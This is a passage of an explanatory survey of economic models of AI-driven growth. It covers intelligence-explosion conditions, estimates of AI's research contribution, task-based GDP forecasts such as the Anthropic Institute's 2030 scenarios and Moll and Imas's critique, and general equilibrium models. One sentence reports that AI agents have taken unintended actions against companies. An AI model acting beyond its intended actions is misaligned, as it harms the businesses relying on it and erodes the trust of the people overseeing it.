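Here μ and η measure how strongly technology improves capability and efficiency, and c is a constant. With σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a software intelligence explosion requires both

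efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition resembles the usual r > 1 condition, but applies to the compute needed to run AI instead of train it. If it fails, the AI workforce grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of research. If the capability condition fails, the remaining human tasks limit progress. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates. The share of human tasks never reaches zero in this model, but it must shrink fast enough for an explosion to occur.

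Nobody can observe μ and η directly, so Tadepalli converts both conditions into ratios of growth rates. Efficiency has been improving about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

He measures capability with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to training compute, which the model holds fixed. To estimate how much research work lies just beyond the current horizon, he uses METR's human data, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

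That figure is uncertain. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, and none has a measured length above 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52. Either this change or setting the elasticity of substitution to zero, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Both changes together would reduce them to about 0.5. METR also chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of real research work.

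Tadepalli accounts for such doubts by running 200,000 simulations that draw each input from a range. The median capability returns are only 2.0, because the ranges for the exponent and the elasticity extend mainly below his central values. Capability returns exceed 1 in 85% of simulations and efficiency returns in 56%. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, and an explosion occurs in these. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence.

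Returns of 1.07 also don't imply a fast takeoff. With β = 0.4, the value used in earlier examples, they correspond to a growth exponent of about 1.03. If technology initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, it takes 6.3 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 6.9 years under exponential growth, and about 36 years to reach infinity.

### The rate of efficiency progress

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. To find out which inputs matter most, he calculated how much knowing each input exactly would reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. He fixed the input at each possible value, let the others vary, measured the remaining variance in the outcome, and averaged the results.

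| Input known exactly | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| Exponent for task lengths | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |
| All inputs except efficiency progress | 24% |

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would therefore help almost twice as much as knowing the other five inputs together. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The growth of time horizons hardly matters, because its range is narrow and capability is rarely the weaker condition.

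Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency progress. The last column shows the efficiency returns that each estimate would give by itself, using his central figure for staff growth.

| Evidence | Annual gain | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2x | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute for pretraining language models | 2.7x | 1/6 | 1.15 |
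| Compute for training image classifiers | 2.5x | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1x | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the first estimate measures the cost of running AI, and it comes from a small set of models over a short period. The last estimate is so low because most known improvements in training become more valuable as developers use more compute. Innovations of this kind account for about 2,700-fold of the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. If compute stopped growing, further improvements like these might bring much smaller gains.

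Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more compute. A laboratory, or an AI, that had to work with fixed compute might look for different methods and find them. Past data can't settle this, because compute has always been growing.

Tadepalli's range for efficiency progress understates this disagreement. Its width is the average of the four sources' margins of error, so disagreement among the sources doesn't widen it. The lowest estimate lies far outside the resulting 95% interval, and if it were correct, no explosion would occur in any simulation. A wider range would probably make efficiency progress account for even more of the uncertainty.

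The breakdown also covers only parameter uncertainty. Tadepalli's equations include the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so experimental compute can't run short in any of the 200,000 simulations. He does allow for it indirectly: if it counts as a research input, inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Whether a shortage of experimental compute could stop an explosion depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute, and Whitfill and Wu got contradictory results on this.

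### Multiplying elasticities around a loop

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network of arrows, each with its own elasticity, so they don't have to choose an equation for how people, AI and experiments combine. They multiply the elasticities around a loop to find its strength. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and a 1% increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3%. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. If existing ideas also help produce new ones with a strength of 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates.

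For their estimate, they rearrange this condition into three factors:

returns to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. This makes the third factor 6.5. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise research productivity by that much.

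To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers consider the survey figure too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

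However, the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the entire fourfold improvement had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. A slowly rising average could therefore still be below the threshold after feedback has become strong enough.

The threshold is just as uncertain, again because estimates of efficiency progress vary. One estimate they cite, which covers all stages of training, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. The conclusion would then change without any new evidence on how much AI helps researchers.

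A second way to estimate the middle factor suggests the opposite. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the existing one. Cunningham and colleagues put this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, laboratories would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI for the factor to reach 0.15. No laboratory has published this share. OpenAI has reported that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so a low share could rise quickly.

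### Temporary and narrow accelerations

Even feedback that passes the threshold may not last. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part free, the total cost falls only by half. Progress speeds up at first, then stalls until AI can improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster.

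METR has tested this with agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. Each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. This suggests that running more copies of the same AI soon brings little benefit on such problems.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at optimising AI training without becoming much better at messier jobs, where training data are scarce and good work is hard to recognise. Algorithms might then improve ever faster with little effect on economic growth. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues does not separate the two, so better software also raises productivity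 in other sectors.

### Why the three answers differ

| | Davidson and colleagues | Tadepalli | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an explosion | Growth faster than exponential | Acceleration that lasts, which in this model leads to infinity at a finite date | Acceleration with outside inputs fixed, even if temporary; "intelligence explosion" means infinity at a finite date |
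| Compute | Grows as output pays for more | Fixed | Fixed in the main estimate |
| Work AI can't do | No lasting bottleneck in the headline results | A bottleneck that shrinks as capability improves | Weakens the feedback over time |
| Main data | Labour's share of income, past returns to research, assumed automation | Efficiency progress, staff growth, time horizons | Algorithmic progress, a capability index, employee surveys |
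| Result | Infinite growth within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | An explosion in 49% of simulations | A gain of about 9% per point, with 15% needed |

The six-year result assumes that AI does all software research, and Davidson and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen. Their simulation also lets compute grow and leaves out bottlenecks. Tadepalli instead assumes that people always keep some tasks, compute is fixed, and a shortage of human labour can't be fully offset. Because r for software is so close to 1, any of these differences can determine whether growth accelerates.

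Tadepalli's figure for the returns to research, 1.07, is almost the same as Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 1. Their conclusions differ mainly because they describe different periods. Tadepalli extends recent growth rates to a future in which AI can do nearly all research tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback so far, with people still doing much of the work.

Under Tadepalli's own equations, both could be right, because feedback could be too weak for an explosion today and still produce one later. If AI can do more kinds of tasks than it has the computing power to take on, research capacity is human labour plus AI labour. When AI supplies 10% of the total, making it 1% more efficient adds only 0.1% to research capacity. With efficiency returns of 1.07, progress then accelerates only once AI supplies more than about 93% of all research labour.

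The three papers' agreement on returns near 1 is not strong evidence, because all three use the same 2024 study of progress in language models and Basil Halperin is an author of two of them.

### Measurements of AI's contribution to research

In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research. Its follow-up report in November, on how often agents complete research tasks, allows a rough test of Tadepalli's capability returns. Those returns depend on how fast the time horizon grows, and earlier calculations from OpenAI's data gave very different growth rates for different methods and success rates.

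| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | Growth, March to October 2026 | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 80% success, shared slope | 4.1x | 4.3 |
| 50% success, separate slopes | 2.6x | 2.9 |
| 80% success, separate slopes | 1.3x | 0.8 |

The last column keeps Tadepalli's other inputs at their central values. He argues that the choice of success rate doesn't matter, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown equally fast on METR's tasks. They may not grow equally fast in real research. If useful automation requires 80% reliability and the slowest growth rate is correct, capability also falls short and is a tighter limit than efficiency. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to determine which row is right.

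Success also varied by type of work in OpenAI's November report, where agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This variation supports dividing research into tasks, but it fits badly with Tadepalli's assumption that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested a more creative part of research in October 2026. Epoch asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Like METR's NanoGPT results, this suggests that AI contributes much less to new methods than to routine work. AI looks stronger at making individual decisions. Cunningham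 and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research choices than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

Anthropic has come closest to measuring capability as Tadepalli defines it. It divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by the time staff spend on them, and rated how far AI has automated each one. But it published only the totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings to replace his estimate from METR's tasks.

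All these measurements cover what AI can do or how much it helps, but they provide little information about efficiency progress. That is the most important input in Tadepalli's model, and it could also reverse the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues. Laboratories could measure it by recording how much compute each new model needs to complete the same research tasks to the same standard, but none appears to have published such a record.

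## Task-based forecasts from slight gains to 15% growth

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth start from the tasks people do at work, estimate how many of them AI will take over or speed up, and calculate the resulting gain to the economy. They give little weight to feedback within AI research. Their models share most of their equations, but the results range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to US economic growth of 15% a year in 2030.

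### One formula and a tenfold difference

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the equation stays fixed and only the numbers change. The formula is

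productivity gain = share of the economy affected × cost saving

If firms save 10% on something that makes up 5% of all spending, the economy gets about 0.5% more output from the same resources. Both forecasts calculate the share affected by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could do by the fraction of those tasks that firms could profitably automate. The cost saving is the saving on labour multiplied by labour's share of the cost.

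| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of output | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| **Share of the economy affected** | 4.6% | 30% | 6.5 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Cost saving** | 14.4% | 22.8% | 1.6 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

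The gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's comes from three inputs, each differing by a factor of 1.5 to 3, which together multiply to a factor of about ten. If Acemoglu had used their figure for exposed tasks and kept his own figures for everything else, he would have forecast 2.0%. If he had also used their figure for profitability, he would have forecast 4.3%.

The formula gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity. Spread over a decade, this rise adds 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in Acemoglu's estimate and 0.68 in Aghion and Bunel's. The boost to growth ends once AI adoption in the affected tasks is complete. The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes.

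### The Anthropic Institute's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger model built on the same foundation for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Co-author Charles Jones's research equation underlies many takeoff models. The model covers the United States until 2030 and calculates gross domestic product (GDP), wages and unemployment as well as productivity. It has a single final good, so it leaves out the price and trade effects that multi-sector models include.

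About 62% of workers have cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI does not affect the rest, who do work such as construction.

AI can change a cognitive task in two ways. If it augments the worker, she keeps the task and gets more done. If it automates the task, capital such as computers does the work, and the money that paid her wage goes to the owners of that capital. Either way, the productivity gain is approximately

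labour's share of income × m × d × a

where m is the share of work that AI can affect, d is the fraction of that work for which firms actually use AI, and a is the fall in cost, measured as a natural logarithm. Labour's share starts at 60%. In the middle scenario for 2030, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%.

GDP rises by more than productivity because the capital stock grows too. Automation increases the demand for capital and raises its return, which leads people to save and invest more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock increases by 3% for each 1% rise in the return.

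Innovation adds very little by 2030. Research receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so its funding grows with the economy. In the most extreme scenario, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher. Better ideas in the model do not automate further tasks, so growth can't reinforce itself as it does in the models of automated research. The model can include gains from self-improving AI only through the assumed values of a.

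The last part of the model describes job search. When demand for cognitive workers falls, some lose their jobs and look for work elsewhere, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, searching in the other group of occupations is only 17% as effective as searching in one's own. Wages in cognitive jobs also adjust slowly, and half of any gap to the market-clearing wage remains after a year.

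### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues ran the model with three sets of inputs. They do not assign probabilities to these scenarios or present them as predictions.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
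| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| **Productivity, relative to no AI** | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| **GDP, relative to no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **Annual GDP growth** | Under 2.5% | About 4% | 15% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year. In the scenarios reported in the Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, American GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion, in 2025 prices. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

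The MIT Stone Center converts the productivity results into annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore below the modest scenario, and Aghion and Bunel's is above the substantial one.

The scenarios differ mainly in how quickly firms adopt AI. The model's starting figures imply that AI did 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, with tasks weighted by what employers pay for them. By 2030 this share rises to 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. In the extreme case, the share grows about twentyfold in three and a half years, and AI does almost half of all cognitive work by the end.

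The split between automation and augmentation has little effect on the productivity formula, but it affects GDP because automation frees workers for other jobs while investors supply more capital for the automated ones. Korinek and colleagues give a closed-form solution for an economy with full employment and a fixed pace of research. In that solution, GDP is 43% higher with the extreme scenario's inputs than it would be without AI. The gain falls to 32% if the automation share and number of new tasks come from the substantial scenario while reach, adoption and cost savings stay the same.

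Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the model with the median answers. The results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP up 8% and cognitive employment down 4% by 2030.

### Capital supply and wage rigidity

Korinek and colleagues test how much their results depend on two uncertain features of the economy, the supply of capital and the rigidity of wages for cognitive work. They set the response of capital at half of a long-run estimate. They acknowledge that this is still faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, but they chose it because computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and attracts investors from around the world.

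With this assumption, the average wage rises in all three scenarios. It falls if capital responds weakly enough, because workers then lose tasks to automation without getting plenty of equipment for the tasks that remain. The table shows the full-employment solution for other values, with all results relative to a path without AI.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its return | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
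|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.8% | −2.0% | +29% | −14% |
| 3% (the paper's assumption) | +8.9% | +1.7% | +43% | +6.5% |
| Unlimited | +10.8% | +5.3% | +58% | +29% |

The supply of capital thus has a large effect on GDP and determines whether the average worker gains or loses. Another model of automation is even more sensitive to it. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, got both growth rates from that model by changing how saving responds.

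Wage rigidity determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. If their wages adjusted every month to clear the market, firms would keep them on at lower pay. The pay cuts would be severe if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, because employing 1% more people on the remaining cognitive tasks would then require a wage about 2% lower, other things equal. If their wages never fell behind those in other jobs, firms would adjust entirely through layoffs.

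The assumed rigidity lies between these cases. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages end up 11.5% below their path without AI, other wages end up 34% above it, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Slow adjustment in the labour market also reduces the GDP gain by about a quarter, from 43% at full employment to 32.4% in the published result.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4–5%

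In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that AI could become vastly more capable without causing double-digit growth. They accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and do not call this a forecast.

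Their baseline is close to Anthropic's substantial scenario, in which growth reaches about 4% in 2030, so the dispute is about the extreme scenario. Moll has also made a bet, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), that he and Andrew Ho will lose if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario would be almost exactly at that threshold. If they lose, they pay $240,000, and if they win, they receive $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%.

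Moll and Imas recommend considering how much richer people will be at some future date before considering growth rates. For people to be twice as rich in 15 years, growth must average 4.7% a year. Being ten times as rich by then would require 16.6% a year, a rate that would make them a hundred times as rich in 30 years.

Standard theory allows such growth if machines can replace workers, but Moll and Imas argue that five other conditions must all hold. Automation must be fast across the whole economy, spending on whatever AI automates must stay high, there must be buyers and investors for the extra output, there must be no destructive cyber incidents, and automated research must produce explosive progress in technology. The Anthropic model reaches 15% growth with explicit equations, so it can be used to test most of these conditions.

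### How fast firms adopt AI

The speed of automation matters as much as Moll and Imas suggest. If firms in the extreme scenario used AI for 30% rather than 60% of the work it could affect, the full-employment gain in GDP by 2030 would fall from 43% to 19%.

The model provides no evidence that the higher figure is realistic, because adoption is an input. Korinek and colleagues based the starting value on data about firms' use of AI and assumed the 2030 values. Recent data point to slower growth in adoption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, cites an index of company spending in which the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. But a business that already pays for AI can use it for many more tasks, so adoption in the model's sense could keep rising even if that share levels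 off.

Automation doesn't have to reach the whole economy, though. The extreme scenario produces 15% growth while leaving every physical job to people.

### Bottlenecks and what people spend money on

The argument about spending starts from Acemoglu's formula, in which making a product more cheaply adds to growth in proportion to the product's share of spending. If a product's cost falls by 30% a year but it accounts for only 2% of spending, it adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth. If people spend a smaller share of their income on the product as it gets cheaper, its contribution shrinks.

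Computing is the standard example. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of earlier decades, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. Growth might have slowed without computers, so this history limits how much one technology has accelerated growth but doesn't show how much it contributed.

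Moll and Imas expect spending to shift to things that AI can't fully produce, including messy jobs, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and what they call relational goods. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas defines the relational sector as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. A ballet is an example.

The Anthropic model already includes this mechanism. Because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a task that becomes four times cheaper gets about half its former share of spending, and the money goes to tasks that AI can't do. The mechanism has little effect by 2030. In the extreme scenario, lowering the elasticity to 0.2, which makes the bottleneck much tighter, reduces the full-employment gain in GDP from 43% to 41%, and raising it to 0.9 increases the gain to 48%. Costs per task fall by only about half and AI does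 less than a third of all work, so the remaining tasks are not yet a severe constraint.

Physical jobs eventually limit growth in this model. If AI did all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's cost savings, GDP would be about 2.35 times its level without AI, which the economy would reach after another four or five years of 15% growth. Even if AI did all cognitive work for free, GDP would reach only about 5.7 times its level without AI, because everyone would be working in the remaining physical jobs. Adding 15 years of ordinary growth would make people about seven times as rich as today, still less than the tenfold increase implied by sustained growth of 16.6% over those 15 years. Double-digit growth in this model is therefore a transition between two levels of income. Moll and Imas's argument is stronger for a 15-year average than for a single year.

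Charles Jones has himself made the strongest case for bottlenecks. In work with Christopher Tonetti, he calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". The latest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), came out in November. In a March draft, they estimated that capital's productivity had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's on the same tasks, so automation helps mainly by moving work to machines that improve quickly. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti found AI would raise output by 4% by 2040.

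Jones co-authored both that estimate and a scenario with a 32% gain by 2030. The two are compatible because the first starts from the history of automation and the second shows what would happen if adoption were very rapid. Coey attributes the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links. Judging by the Anthropic model, the assumed speed of adoption matters far more than weak links for forecasts to 2030.

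As Davidson and colleagues showed, automating new tasks fast enough can outweigh this drag. Robots could also remove the remaining bottleneck. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that AI able to do people's cognitive work would cause robots to spread rapidly, and calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He drops the assumption that keeps the Anthropic model's economy below 5.7 times its ordinary level. His result also requires AI to run mines, factories and construction sites without people, which would take far more than automating office work.

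### Who buys the output and who pays for the machines

The Anthropic model assumes that the economy sells whatever it can produce, so it provides little information about demand. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that unemployment in their model can't reduce spending and cause further job losses.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay from Imas's newsletter, uses a simple example to show how automation could reduce production. Workers catch fish and harvest coconuts for wealthy owners, who already eat as much as they want. If machines take over the fishing, the workers all harvest coconuts, fish becomes cheap, and everyone can be better off. But if machines also take over the coconuts, workers have no wages to spend and the owners don't want more food, so production could fall.

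In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% while GDP rises by 32.4%, so workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of capital, who would have to consume or invest an extra amount equal to about a third of GDP for the economy to sell its output. Unlike on the island, wealthy people can buy new kinds of goods, build more machines or pay taxes that fund transfers to workers. The interview with Imas and Trammell covers why a collapse in demand is unlikely. A temporary shortfall could still slow growth well before 2030, and the model excludes that possibility.

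Investment is a more serious problem. The published figures for GDP and labour's share imply a capital stock about 57% larger than it would be without AI. Since the model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, the extra capital is worth roughly $66 trillion. Spread over the three and a half years from mid-2026, that is $19 trillion a year on top of normal investment, or more than half of American GDP. Epoch AI estimates that the whole world currently invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres.

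The model allows foreign investors to supply part of the money, but the requirement still makes 15% growth by 2030 look much less plausible than the assumptions about AI alone would suggest. The formula for capital supply comes from Moll and two co-authors and describes an adjustment that takes decades. Korinek and colleagues halved the response to allow for their shorter horizon, but that reduction may be far too small.

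### Automated research, cyber incidents and the reply

Moll and Imas list explosive technological progress from automated research among the necessary conditions. The Anthropic model is a counterexample in one sense, since it reaches 15% growth with an innovation effect of less than 1%. But it does so by assuming that AI's reach and cost savings improve quickly, and that improvement may itself require automated research. A research explosion matters more for sustaining double-digit growth after AI has taken over most cognitive work.

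The model omits catastrophes and financial disruption, so it doesn't account for cyber incidents. These could reduce growth by destroying valuable systems or by making firms afraid to give AI access to them. Nolan suggests that recent cases of AI agents taking unintended actions against companies may already have damaged trust. Neither the essay nor the model includes an estimate of how large such losses would have to be to rule out double-digit growth.

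Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may not record all of the benefits. If AI gives people free medical advice that they used to pay for, they could be better off while measured output falls.

Korinek and colleagues do not appear to have answered the essay directly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the extreme scenario's $44 trillion at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2026. He conceded that the figure sounded far-fetched but said it followed from continued improvement in the technology and that reaching it would require new industries and inventions, the Financial Express reports. His defense doesn't rebut Moll and Imas, who already accept that the technology will keep improving. According to Nolan, Clark has also said that AI will spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, which supports their argument about adoption.

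### AI as a tool or as a worker

The forecasts so far mostly vary how much AI does and how fast. The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) instead compares two kinds of AI. In its "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In its "Agent World", AI can do their jobs alone, and its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow.

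Copying matters because lasting growth in Jones's equation depends on how fast the number of researchers rises. Copies of an AI researcher add to that number directly, whereas a better tool raises growth only temporarily. Korinek and colleagues assume that ideas become harder to find at a rate that lets a research workforce growing by 1% a year sustain productivity growth of about 0.3% a year. Under the same assumption, a workforce growing by 30% a year would sustain about 10%. Copies also create a feedback loop, since they make the economy larger and a larger economy can run more of them.

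Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 many times with different inputs. Growth was on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World than in Tool World, with a median difference of 2.6. Tool World grew only 0.2 points faster than the historical baseline, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Average growth in Agent World was 4% to 6%, so even with workers that can be copied, growth in a typical simulation was similar to Moll and Imas's baseline.

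The average includes a few explosive cases. When AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, growth by 2045 was 25 or more percentage points faster than in Tool World. In some simulations, Agent World's economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger. The report gives the typical ratio of the two economies in 2045 as about three, 3.6 and nearly four in different places. A steady difference of 3.8 points over 20 years would produce a ratio of only about 2.1, and the median difference would produce a ratio of 1.7, so the explosive cases probably account for much of the gap between these ratios and the reported ones.

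The most important inputs were the compute needed to run one agent and the share of economic output invested in compute. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grew faster than Agent World, because Agent World had inefficient agents and too few computers to run them, and even agents that can do every job add little if each costs more to run than a person costs to employ.

Sytsma calculates that giving up Agent World would make economic sense only if doing so brought other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. This range is an upper estimate of what society would give up, because Sytsma assumes that developers already know how to make autonomous AI safe. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the transition for displaced workers.

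The Anthropic model allows a narrower version of the same comparison, without any copying of researchers. Both cases use the extreme scenario's reach, adoption and cost savings, and assume full employment and no new human tasks. If AI only augments workers, GDP in 2030 is 21% higher than it would be without AI, and the average wage is 19% higher. If AI automates every task it affects, GDP is 46% higher but the average wage is only about 4% higher. Treating AI as a worker more than doubles the gain in output, and most of that gain goes to the owners of the machines.

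## General equilibrium models of AI adoption

The Anthropic model has only one final good, so it can't show which industries expand or which countries gain from trade. Economists study these effects with computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which they have long used to analyse tariffs and taxes.

### From an input-output table to a new equilibrium

A CGE model starts from an input-output table. Each column lists what an industry pays other industries, workers and owners of capital, and each row shows who buys an industry's output. The modeller writes equations for how firms and households respond to prices, then sets the parameters so that the model without AI reproduces the table.

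The modeler then introduces a shock, such as a fall in the cost of some tasks. Suppose accounting makes up 10% of a retailer's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The retailer's costs fall by 2%, and competition forces it to cut prices by the same amount. Its customers, some of them firms, now have money to spend on other things. Some accountants need different work, which changes wages, and investors buy more computers. A program adjusts prices and wages until supply equals demand in every market. The effect of AI is the difference between the new equilibrium and the old one.

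### Australia's tasks and occupations

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, model the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. Each occupation consists of many tasks, and a firm can assign each task to a worker alone, a worker using AI, or equipment running AI. The firm picks the cheapest option, so the amount of automation depends on wages and prices. AI services are a fixed bundle of imported hardware (35%), computer services (30%), telecommunications (21%), and electricity and other utilities, so wider use of AI raises demand for all of these.

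The shock is based on scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency that used language models to rate how far AI could assist with or automate each occupation's tasks. The employment-weighted averages are 0.64 for assistance and 0.38 for automation. Lennox and Dixon interpret each score as the share of tasks on which that use of AI would pay off if AI services were free and the other use were unavailable.

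The scores provide no information about how much AI saves on each task. Lennox and Dixon assume that the gains follow a Fréchet distribution, in which most are modest and a few are very large. The share of tasks on which AI multiplies a worker's productivity by more than x is

1 − exp(−(κ/x)^α)

They choose κ so that this share equals the score when x is 1. The parameter α determines how rare the large gains are. The table applies the formula to an occupation with the average assistance score and leaves out the cost of AI services.

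| α | Median productivity gain on suitable tasks | Share of all tasks on which productivity more than doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 12% |
| 5 (reference case) | 21% | 3% |
| 7 | 15% | 0.8% |

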